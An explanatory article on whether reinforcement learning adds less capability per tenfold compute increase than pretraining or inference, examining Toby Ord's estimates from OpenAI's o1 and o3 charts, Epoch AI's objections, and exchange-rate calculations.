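# Arguments that reinforcement learning buys less capability per tenfold increase in compute than pretraining

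## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute

Developers build large language models mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. Since late 2024 they have also spent fast-growing amounts of computing power on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that a tenfold increase in RL compute adds far less capability than a tenfold increase in either pretraining compute or inference compute, which a finished model uses while it works on an answer.

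The claim matters because so much past progress came from adding compute. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to that. Forecasts that extend the trend assume that more compute will continue to raise capability at roughly the old rate. If developers now put the extra compute into RL and gain less from it, progress will be slower than those forecasts imply. Ord fears that the field may be losing its ability to "effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". The research institute Epoch AI at least partly disagrees: its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on RL scaling as thin and argues that better methods have probably raised the returns since the first reasoning models.

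### Tokens, FLOP and the base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

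Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) uses a common rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter for every training token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $6 million of processor time at typical rental prices.

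In pretraining, the model trains on text that people have already written, and at every position the training algorithm raises the probability of the token that comes next. It maximises the average of log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where π is the probability that the model gives to token xₜ after the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that every token counts equally, whatever its quality or usefulness. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about the world, but it only continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question.

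### One maths problem through a training step

The RL in this dispute mostly rewards answers that a program can check. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, but the program checks only the result. An episode is one complete attempt, from prompt to reward.

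*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a recipe of this kind in detail. To see how it works, suppose a problem asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The correct answer is 1. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If four attempts end in the right answer, the checker scores those four 1 and the other twelve 0, so the average score is 0.25.

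The algorithm then works out an "advantage" for each attempt, a measure of how far the attempt beat the group:

A = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Finally, the algorithm changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens of the four correct attempts more likely and those of the twelve wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Researchers call this a policy-gradient step. The policy is the model's way of choosing its next token, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters. The model should now succeed a little more often on similar problems.

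The method crudely gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so if a correct solution followed a wrong approach before recovering, the update reinforces the wrong approach too. The useful steps stand out from the accidental ones only over many attempts. Rare successes also get more weight than common ones. If only one attempt out of 16 had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87.

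If all 16 attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem despite the compute used. RL therefore depends on a base model good enough to succeed sometimes.

DeepSeek ran this procedure on 32 problems at a time for 10,400 steps. It also rewarded correct formatting and limited how far one update could move the model. Accuracy on AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek at first capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens, so 16 attempts at one problem could use over half a million tokens and produce 16 scores, each either zero or one.

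Wang and colleagues show that pretraining fits the same formula as the policy-gradient step, with human text in place of the model's own attempts and a weight of 1 on every token. The model can therefore learn from every token in pretraining, whereas a pass-or-fail episode of many thousands of tokens gives it at most one bit of information. Ord builds a separate argument on this contrast.

### Who pays, and when

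After training, a developer can still get better answers from a model by letting it generate more tokens before it responds. The compute this uses is called inference compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reported that accuracy rose smoothly both with more RL and with more time spent thinking.

A developer pays for pretraining and RL once and can spread the cost over every later user, but it pays for inference each time somebody asks a question. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training and then serves ten billion answers at one cent of compute each. Doubling either the training budget or the length of the chain of thought would add one cent per answer. Serving more customers would lower the added training cost per answer, but not the added inference cost. Ord notes that the leading developers already spend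 more on running their models than they did on training them, so multiplying the inference compute per answer multiplies the larger of the two costs.

The effects of RL and inference compute are hard to separate in practice. DeepSeek's model produced steadily longer chains of thought as it trained, though nobody had told it to write more. RL partly works by teaching a model to make good use of a longer chain of thought, and users must then pay for the extra length. Epoch AI accepts this point, which Ord makes, but doubts that the added cost will last, because it roughly estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

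### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from charts that plot benchmark score on the vertical axis against compute on the horizontal axis. The compute axis is nearly always logarithmic, with evenly spaced marks at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each tenfold step is called an order of magnitude. A straight line on such a chart means that the score rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude. Depending on the slope, each further gain of a given size requires ten times as much compute as the last, or a hundred times.

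The slope is the number of points gained per order of magnitude. If the score follows a + s × log₁₀(compute), then gaining G points takes G/s orders of magnitude, which means multiplying compute by 10^(G/s). Halving the slope doubles the exponent, and doubling an exponent squares the number. Here are two invented lines that both start from a score of 30%:

| Target score | Compute needed at 20 points per tenfold | Compute needed at 10 points per tenfold |
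|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10× | 100× |
| 70% | 100× | 10,000× |
| 90% | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Suppose performance is plotted against the logarithm of compute, and one line has half the slope of another. A modest gain that takes 10 times more compute on the steeper line takes 100 times more on the shallower one. A large gain that takes 1,000 times more compute on the steeper line takes 1,000,000 times more on the shallower one. Ord's estimates for RL and inference fit this pattern, with 10,000 times more RL compute giving the same gain as 100 times more inference compute.

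The difference can also be expressed in years. In 2025, Epoch AI put the growth of total training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, an increase of two orders of magnitude takes a little over three years, and an increase of four orders takes more than six and a half years.

On a logarithmic axis, however, going from $1 million to $10 million covers the same distance as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, so the chart doesn't show how much more the second increase costs. A shallow slope is tolerable while the sums are small.

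### Shifts, slopes and ceilings

Suppose a new algorithm reaches every score with a third of the compute. On the chart, the whole line shifts left by about half an order of magnitude and stays parallel to the old one. Such a shift saves the same proportion of compute at every score, but if gaining another 20 points took 100 times more compute before, it still does.

A steeper slope saves more compute the higher the target score. Moving from the shallow line in the table to the steep one cuts the compute needed to reach 50% tenfold, and the compute needed to reach 90% a thousandfold. Several scores along each line are needed to distinguish a shift from a change of slope, because either could produce the same result when each of two models has only one score.

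Everyone expects RL methods to improve, but much of the dispute depends on whether improvements shift the RL curve or make it steeper. If the improvements since o1 have only shifted the curve, the slope in OpenAI's 2024 chart still describes how much capability the next tenfold increase in RL compute will add. If they have made it steeper, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the old slope is a poor guide.

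No such line can stay straight for ever, because accuracy cannot pass 100%. A benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones. A weak model solves very few, and somewhat more compute hardly helps. Then comes a stretch in which many problems fall within reach at about the same time, and after that only the hardest remain. The result is an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that their RL runs followed a curve of this form:

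R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute, which may be well below 100%. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, so a smaller C_mid shifts the curve to the left. B sets the steepness of the curve.

The slope depends on where on the curve it is measured. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0, the ceiling is 100% and B is 1. The score is then 1% at a hundredth of the midpoint compute, 9% at a tenth, 50% at the midpoint, 91% at ten times the midpoint and 99% at a hundred times. Successive tenfold increases therefore add 8, 41, 41 and 8 percentage points. Comparing the slopes of two curves means little unless they cover the same benchmark and roughly the same range of scores.

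The slope also depends on the ceiling, A. At the midpoint it is about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) per order of magnitude, so a recipe with a higher ceiling will look steeper there even if B is the same. The effects of A and B therefore can't be separated by fitting a straight line through the middle of the data. Ord interprets the straight lines in OpenAI's charts as the central part of a larger S-curve, which is reasonable but leaves open where the curve would level off.

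### From o1 to Ord's essays

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two charts on logarithmic axes, one showing AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) discussed the new type of chart. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April and wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it had increased both RL training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. On 9 July, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) described an RL run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 processors, with over ten times more compute than before.

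Ord published his main essays that autumn. The essay on the information in each episode appeared on 19 September, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) on 3 October, and the essay on the slopes of OpenAI's charts on 20 October. Epoch AI published its reply on 16 February 2026.

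## Reinforcement learning against inference compute on OpenAI's charts

The two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement have the same vertical axis, the share of AIME problems the model solves with a single attempt at each, so their slopes are directly comparable. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay that he turned into a paper the next month, Ord found that the line for RL compute is almost exactly half as steep as the line for inference compute. He used that ratio to estimate how much compute RL needs.

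### From half the slope to 10,000 times the compute

OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord could tell that each covered almost exactly a factor of 100. Ord's paper adds a later version of the charts that shows relative amounts of compute and confirms the hundredfold span. Over that span, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

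The inference line climbs from 20% to 80% over two orders of magnitude, a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. The RL line gains 33 points over two orders of magnitude, or 16.5 per tenfold increase, which Ord rounds to 15, half the inference rate. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times more RL compute, to match the 60 points o1 gained from 100 times more inference compute.

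The rounding has a larger effect than it seems to. With 16.5 points instead of 15, the answer is 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times. If Ord misread each end of the RL line by two points, which is easy to do with dots on a small chart, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 14,000 times.

A straight line is only an approximation, and using an S-curve instead gives Ord's round number of 10,000. On an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant. Going from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold improvement, so each of the two tenfold increases in inference compute multiplied the odds by four. Going from 33% to 66% changes them from about 1:2 to 2:1, so each of the two tenfold increases in RL compute multiplied them by two. At that rate, a sixteenfold improvement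 takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more RL compute. This assumes that the ceiling for RL is close to 100%. With a much lower ceiling, more RL might never have brought o1 to 80%.

Ord also states his result for a smaller step: ten times more RL is worth about three times more inference. This version deserves more confidence because errors in a slope compound over several orders of magnitude. The misreadings that make the large figure vary from 1,700 to 14,000 make the small one vary only from 3.0 to 4.1.

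Ord finds that the inference line for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, has nearly the same slope on a practice exam called OTIS Mock AIME as o1's line. The scores of several OpenAI models rise at a similar rate on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He concedes that with other combinations of model, benchmark and technique, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

Ord's ratio applies to longer chains of thought, and other ways of spending inference compute can be much less productive. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Using a thousand times more inference compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by less than five, or about 1.7 per tenfold increase, which is slightly less than RL gave.

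### The o3 training curve

When OpenAI launched o3, it showed another training chart, using a different version of AIME. It covers three orders of magnitude of training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Ord reads the scores as rising from about 26% to 88%, which is 62 percentage points over four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 per tenfold increase. Each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.1, close to the factor of two on the older chart.

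This is the strongest of Ord's cross-checks because the data cover a 10,000-fold range, so he doesn't have to extrapolate. It is only partly independent, since the o1 data again cover three of the four orders of magnitude. The new evidence is that o3 continued at about the same rate.

The presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI thinks it most likely measures RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis included pretraining, that version would have had far too little training to solve AIME problems. The reasoning is convincing, but Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company counts this compute.

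How RL compute is counted can change the slope. Suppose o1 had received earlier RL that OpenAI left out of its charts, using as much compute as the smallest amount plotted. An apparent increase from 1 unit to 100 would really be an increase from 2 to 101, or about fiftyfold. The 33-point gain on the original RL chart would then be 19 points per tenfold increase instead of 16.5.

### Fewer tokens for the same score

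Ord's rule that ten times more RL is worth three times more inference also implies that a finished model with ten times more RL than its predecessor should match the predecessor's scores with a third of the inference compute.

OpenAI disclosed that it trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. Ord reads OpenAI's chart as showing that o3 reaches the same scores as o1 with about a third as many tokens, but the company headed the charts "Cost vs performance". If the horizontal axis shows money, a lower cost per token could account for part of the gap.

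Ord finds the same factor of three between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. He compares them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. His finding is broadly consistent with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which reports that GPT-5 performed better than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, a reduction by a factor of two to five.

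The saving varies along the curves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5 used only 22% fewer tokens than o3 when it achieved its best SWE-bench score, though it also solved more of the problems (74.9% against 69.1%). The test conditions differed slightly, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt urging thorough checking, which had not helped o3.

A larger problem is that neither announcement gives a figure for GPT-5's RL compute. Ord infers another tenfold increase because it would fit the gap between the curves. But that inference assumes the rule he is checking, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. Some increase is likely, since Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI was concentrating on scaling up post-training, the stage that includes RL.

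The comparison depends heavily on the size of that increase. If RL compute grew only threefold, a threefold saving in tokens would mean that scaling RL helps as much as scaling inference by the same factor. If RL compute grew a hundredfold for the same saving, matching 100 times more inference would take about 100 million times more RL. Even with Ord's tenfold increase, OpenAI's range of token savings is too wide to settle the comparison. Matching 100 times more inference would take about 700 times more RL if the saving is fivefold, and more than 4 million times more if it is twofold.

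| Comparison | Ord's reading | Source of the compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| o1, more inference | 20% to 80% over 100× | Axis, with relative numbers in a later version |
| o1, more RL | 33% to 66% over 100× | Axis, with relative numbers in a later version |
| o1 and o3 during training | 26% to 88% over 10,000× | Axis, which OpenAI did not explain |
| o1 against o3 | Same score for a third of the inference, after 10× more RL | OpenAI's statement |
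| o3 against GPT-5 | Same score for a third of the tokens, after 10× more RL | Ord's inference |

Ord has no comparable training curves from other companies, which mostly keep them confidential. He argues that none of these companies can be scaling RL much better than OpenAI, because their models are roughly as capable as OpenAI's. But similar capability is weak evidence that the curves have similar slopes, unless the companies also used similar amounts of compute.

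### How much of the gain needs longer reasoning

The charts show what more RL does to a model that already reasons. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord had examined the earlier step, from a model without reasoning training to one with it. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor, which users call Sonnet 3.6, and assumed that Anthropic had built the newer model on the older one.

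Sonnet 3.7 can reason at different lengths, so Ord plotted its scores against the number of tokens and drew a line through them. He measured the benefit of RL at equal length as the older model's distance below this line at the length of its answers. The rise along the line from there to Sonnet 3.7's best score is the benefit of longer reasoning. On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Sonnet 3.7's longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's.

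| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who assembled the data, had earlier suggested that each source supplied about half of the gain. They measured the benefit of RL by switching off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning. They noted that even with reasoning off, its answers were about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this difference.

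Ord points out two weaknesses. If Sonnet 3.7 had a better base model than Sonnet 3.6, some of the gain at equal length came from that rather than from RL, which would strengthen his conclusion. The 92% figure for the mock AIME is partly an artefact of drawing a straight line so close to zero, but with an S-curve the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer output.

*T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows a further difficulty with dividing the credit this way, because the team had access to every stage of training. They taught an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to imitate written examples of trial and error and self-checking, then trained it with RL. To measure the effect of reasoning length, they cut off each chain of thought at a chosen limit and had the original base model write a final answer from what remained.

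Before RL, the model scored about 25% on AIME, and raising the length limit hardly helped. Raising it still helped little after 30% of the RL steps, but it helped a good deal after 60%. After all the RL steps, accuracy was 30% at the shortest limit and 50% at the longest.

Ord's method would credit RL with the difference at the shortest limit, which is 5 points or a little more, and longer reasoning with the other 20. But one could equally give the untrained model more room to think first, which achieves almost nothing, and RL then adds about 25 points. Most of the gain requires both RL and longer reasoning, and Ord assigns all of this joint gain to inference. That is reasonable for working out who pays, since users must buy the extra tokens every time, but misleading for estimating how much capability would be lost without RL.

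### Longer answers within the RL slope

The same overlap affects the original o1 charts. Hou and colleagues found that their model's answers grew longer as RL went on, as DeepSeek's did. If OpenAI did not limit how long each successive version of o1 could think, some of the rise on the RL chart came from extra inference compute.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Over the straight part of the curves, suppose that

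score = constant + a × log₁₀(RL compute) + b × log₁₀(tokens per answer)

Here a is the gain from ten times more RL compute at a fixed answer length, and b is the gain from ten times more tokens per answer. Ord reads b as 30 points. If tokens per answer grow in proportion to RL compute raised to the power g, the slope of the RL chart is a + g × b, which Ord reads as about 15 points.

If answers doubled in length with each tenfold increase in RL compute, then g is 0.3, and longer answers contribute 9 of the 15 points, leaving 6 for RL itself. If answers tripled, the added length would account for nearly the whole slope. OpenAI has not said how much reasoning time it gave each version, but it did increase both reasoning time and RL compute between o1 and o3.

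Comparing o1 and o3 at equal scores gives a separate estimate of a. If ten times more RL cuts the tokens needed by a factor of three, a is half of b, or 15 points. But on the RL chart, a + g × b is also about 15. Either g is close to zero, meaning that answers barely lengthened during training, or o3 had advantages besides more RL. The second explanation is quite plausible. Ord himself warns that comparisons between released models include every other improvement, which exaggerates the benefit of RL.

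If longer answers contributed to the RL slope, then RL at a fixed length is even less productive than Ord estimates, which would strengthen his argument. His exchange rate is also harder to interpret because RL changes how much a model gains from extra inference compute. OpenAI's inference chart is for a model that had already had a great deal of RL. The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that, without that training, 100 times more tokens would have raised the score far less. The rate therefore applies to a developer choosing between more RL and more inference for an existing reasoning model. It gives no reason to think that a developer could have skipped RL and reached the same performance by using more inference.

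### Epoch AI's objection to the data

Epoch AI agrees that Ord's cross-checks are broadly consistent with one another, but finds it hard to draw strong conclusions from them. The slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers, and scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders can't see. Epoch AI would treat the figure of 10,000 "with a grain of salt".

The relative numbers in Ord's paper resolve the complaint about the axes, at least for the span of the o1 charts, but they don't resolve the other issues. OpenAI has not disclosed which problems it trained on, how it chose them, or whether it changed its methods between o1 and o3, and a different RL recipe can produce a different slope. Epoch AI also doubts that OpenAI was trying hard to save RL compute while RL was still a small part of the total cost.

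In addition, every RL training curve in the argument comes from AIME, an exam with only 15 questions per paper, so the slope may not generalise to other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. If that version also had ten times o1's RL compute, the gain per tenfold increase was about one and a half times the gain on the o3 chart. This is weak evidence for a steeper slope, because OpenAI says only that o3 had "significantly greater" compute, and longer reasoning or better use of tools may have contributed to the gain.

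Epoch AI largely agrees with Ord about the choice developers face between more inference and more RL. When a model can solve a task at all by using more inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. Epoch AI suggests that Ord may underestimate inference, because he mostly leaves out techniques such as generating many answers and choosing the best. The results for o1 with 64 and 1,000 attempts suggest that these techniques can raise the score, but at a much lower rate than longer reasoning.

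### Tasks that more inference could not solve

The agreement covers only tasks that a model could already do with enough inference. Epoch AI argues that RL also lets models perform tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference, such as many of those used by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. For such tasks, there is no exchange rate between RL and inference compute.

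OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave o1 further RL on programming and had it generate 10,000 solutions to each part of each problem. It scored 213 points out of 600 with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal, when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions. o3, which had more RL, scored 396 with the usual limit while generating only about 1,000 solutions per problem.

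Sampling ten times as many solutions did not make up for less RL. This doesn't contradict Ord's estimate, which concerns longer chains of thought, and o3 may have used more tokens in each solution. But treating ten times more RL as equivalent to three times more inference would be a poor way to predict results in this contest.

Ord can reply that RL makes harder tasks possible mainly by letting models work productively for longer. Epoch AI agrees, and adds that harder tasks often take more steps. RL does not seem to let models do more of those steps in the computation for each token.

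Whether the longer outputs give users worse value depends on the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring the cost of inference as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. If a model spends ten times as much on a task that would take a person ten times as long, that fraction stays the same. The AIME problems stayed the same size as the chains of thought grew, so the extra tokens made each answer more expensive for the same work. When a model moves from an hour's programming to a day's, much of the extra expense may reflect the larger job.

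## The estimate that reinforcement learning needs a million times more compute

The o1 and o3 charts compare RL with inference compute but not with pretraining. Ord estimates the comparison with pretraining using two older studies of how far training and inference compute can substitute for each other. He calls the result an educated guess.

Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord infers from the two studies that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs roughly twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, so a gain the size of a GPT generation would take six orders of magnitude instead of three, or about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

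Ord illustrates the figure with Grok 4. To scale its training up a million times, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 processors with five data centres as large as the original, and use five years' worth of the world's electricity to run them. He concludes that scaling RL further looks unable to deliver even one more jump of that size.

The calculation has a simple form:

orders of magnitude of RL = orders of magnitude of pretraining × k × r

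Here k is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that match one of training compute, and r is the number of orders of magnitude of RL compute that match one of inference compute. Ord uses k = 1.5 and r = 2, so matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is two orders of magnitude, takes 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 orders of magnitude of RL compute. With these values, RL compute has to grow by the cube of the factor by which pretraining compute would have grown.

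Small errors in k and r change the estimate a lot because the two are multiplied in an exponent. The estimate of a million would fall to about 7,000 if both true values were 20% lower, and rise to about 440 million if both were 20% higher.

### Self-play on a Hex board

One of Ord's two sources for k is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned by playing against themselves using AlphaZero, an algorithm that searches through possible continuations before each move and trains the network on the stronger play that results.

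Jones then varied how much the trained agents searched during a game, from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let agents play equally well with about 15 times less inference compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute would therefore replace a 225-fold (15 × 15) increase in inference compute, compared with Ord's 1,000-fold. With k from Jones and r from Ord, RL would need about 50,000 times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

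A more awkward problem is that the training in this experiment is itself RL. The networks started from random play and never saw a human game. Taken literally, the result means that ten times more RL was equivalent to 15 times more inference, whereas Ord infers from o1 that it is equivalent to about three times more. At those rates, matching 100 times more inference would take about 50 times more RL in Hex and 10,000 times more for o1.

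Ord's use of the study is still defensible, because AlphaZero training resembles pretraining in some ways. Jones increased both network size and training length, as developers do in pretraining, while RL on a language model usually starts from a base model of fixed size. AlphaZero also gives the network something to imitate at every move, so the network learns from much more than the final result. But the argument is an analogy based on networks of at most eight layers playing a single game.

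### Techniques with different limits

Ord's other source is a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who compared several ways of exchanging training compute for inference compute. Their estimates, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces, give each technique a maximum range. Converted from orders of magnitude, they are:

| Technique | Largest exchange in training compute | Largest exchange in inference compute |
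|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Tree search | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that a technique can typically cut either training or inference compute tenfold if the other increases by somewhat more than tenfold. Only repeated sampling, when answers take little compute to check (for example, by running a program against tests), can make up for a hundredfold difference in training compute by itself. At that technique's average rate, this requires 10,000 times more inference compute. Developers can often combine techniques to go further, so Ord's figure of 1,000 is a reasonable compromise, but it does not describe any single technique. Villalobos and Atkinson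 gave no figures for chain of thought, the technique that reasoning models depend on.

Ord had earlier read the same two studies slightly differently. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he wrote that ten times more inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pretraining, and suggested 0.7 as a rule of thumb. At 0.7, 100 times more pretraining is worth about 720 times more inference, and the estimate for RL falls to about 520,000 times more compute.

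### Exchange rates for recent models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens they needed to reach the same score. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models in one group needed 1.6 million tokens, while the best models with about ten times more training compute needed 111,300. The paper describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost the same as in Hex.

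Even that figure may be too high as an estimate of compute, because models with less training are often smaller and use less compute per token. The groups also contain models from different companies with different amounts of RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Ord's formula gives a wide range of answers for these rates. The last column uses r = 1.8, which follows from the o1 chart without Ord's rounding.

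| Source of k | Inference worth 100× training | RL worth 100× training, r = 2 | RL worth 100× training, r = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exchange | 100× | 10,000× | 4,300× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from token counts | 210× | 43,000× | 16,000× |
| Jones | 225× | 51,000× | 19,000× |
| Ord's Forethought essay | 720× | 520,000× | 160,000× |
| Ord's paper | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 280,000× |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 10,000× | 100,000,000× | 19,000,000× |

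Two of the measured rates give estimates around 20 times lower than Ord's, but this has a limited effect on his conclusion. If compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years and a 50,000-fold increase takes nearly eight.

However, a single rate can't describe every task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times more training compute. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests models on customer-service tasks. Scores also levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and beyond that point extra inference could not replace training.

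### Two kinds of inference in one calculation

Ord's formula also requires "inference" to mean the same thing in both exchange rates. His value of r comes from longer chains of thought, but much of the inference in his sources for k is search or repeated sampling.

On AIME, o1 gained much less from sampling than from longer reasoning, so about 170 times more RL compute would have matched the gain from choosing among 1,000 attempts. If 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more *sampling*, RL could match that pretraining gain with a 170-fold increase in compute instead of a millionfold one.

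This figure is no more reliable than Ord's, because it combines one model's exam results with an exchange rate from other models and tasks. But the two figures come from the same reasoning and differ by a factor of about 6,000. The choice of inference technique therefore affects the estimate more than any of the measurement errors in the table.

### What a millionfold gap implies for spending

Even if the million-fold estimate is right, it makes RL sound like a worse use of compute than it would be. Epoch AI's analysis shows that, when training and inference substitute for each other at a steady rate, a developer minimises the total compute needed for a given level of performance by dividing it in proportion to the gain from each per tenfold increase.

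By Ord's estimates, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase in RL compute, and a tenfold increase in inference compute improves it as much as a hundredfold increase in RL compute. Extending Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute to all three uses gives half to pretraining, a third to inference and a sixth to RL. The millionfold gap arises only when a developer tries to get the whole gain from RL.

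The estimate also concerns the next increase in RL, whereas the first use of a new method can cost far less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some enhancements after pretraining improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1% of the cost. These one-off gains are little evidence of how much capability each further tenfold increase in compute would add.

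### What counts as an equal gain

Exchange rates are meaningful only if both sides produce the same improvement, but Ord's calculation uses several measures of improvement. The rate from Hex is based on strength at a board game, the rate from o1 is based on accuracy on a maths exam, and a GPT generation is an improvement in nearly everything a language model does.

Researchers usually measure pretraining by loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures give GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

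The RL that produced o1 therefore achieved nothing as measured by loss, and no amount of RL could match a GPT generation on that measure. The index shows a substantial gain, although some of the 15.5 points came from o1's longer reasoning. Accuracy on selected tasks can overstate RL's gains as much as loss understates them. A model that has practised contest maths with RL may improve greatly on AIME without learning any more history, whereas a larger pretraining run would probably help with both.

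In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked up relevant training documents and combined several answers. Together, these methods raised its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, by at least as much as 11 times more pretraining would have. Looking up documents helped more in science and engineering than in the humanities.

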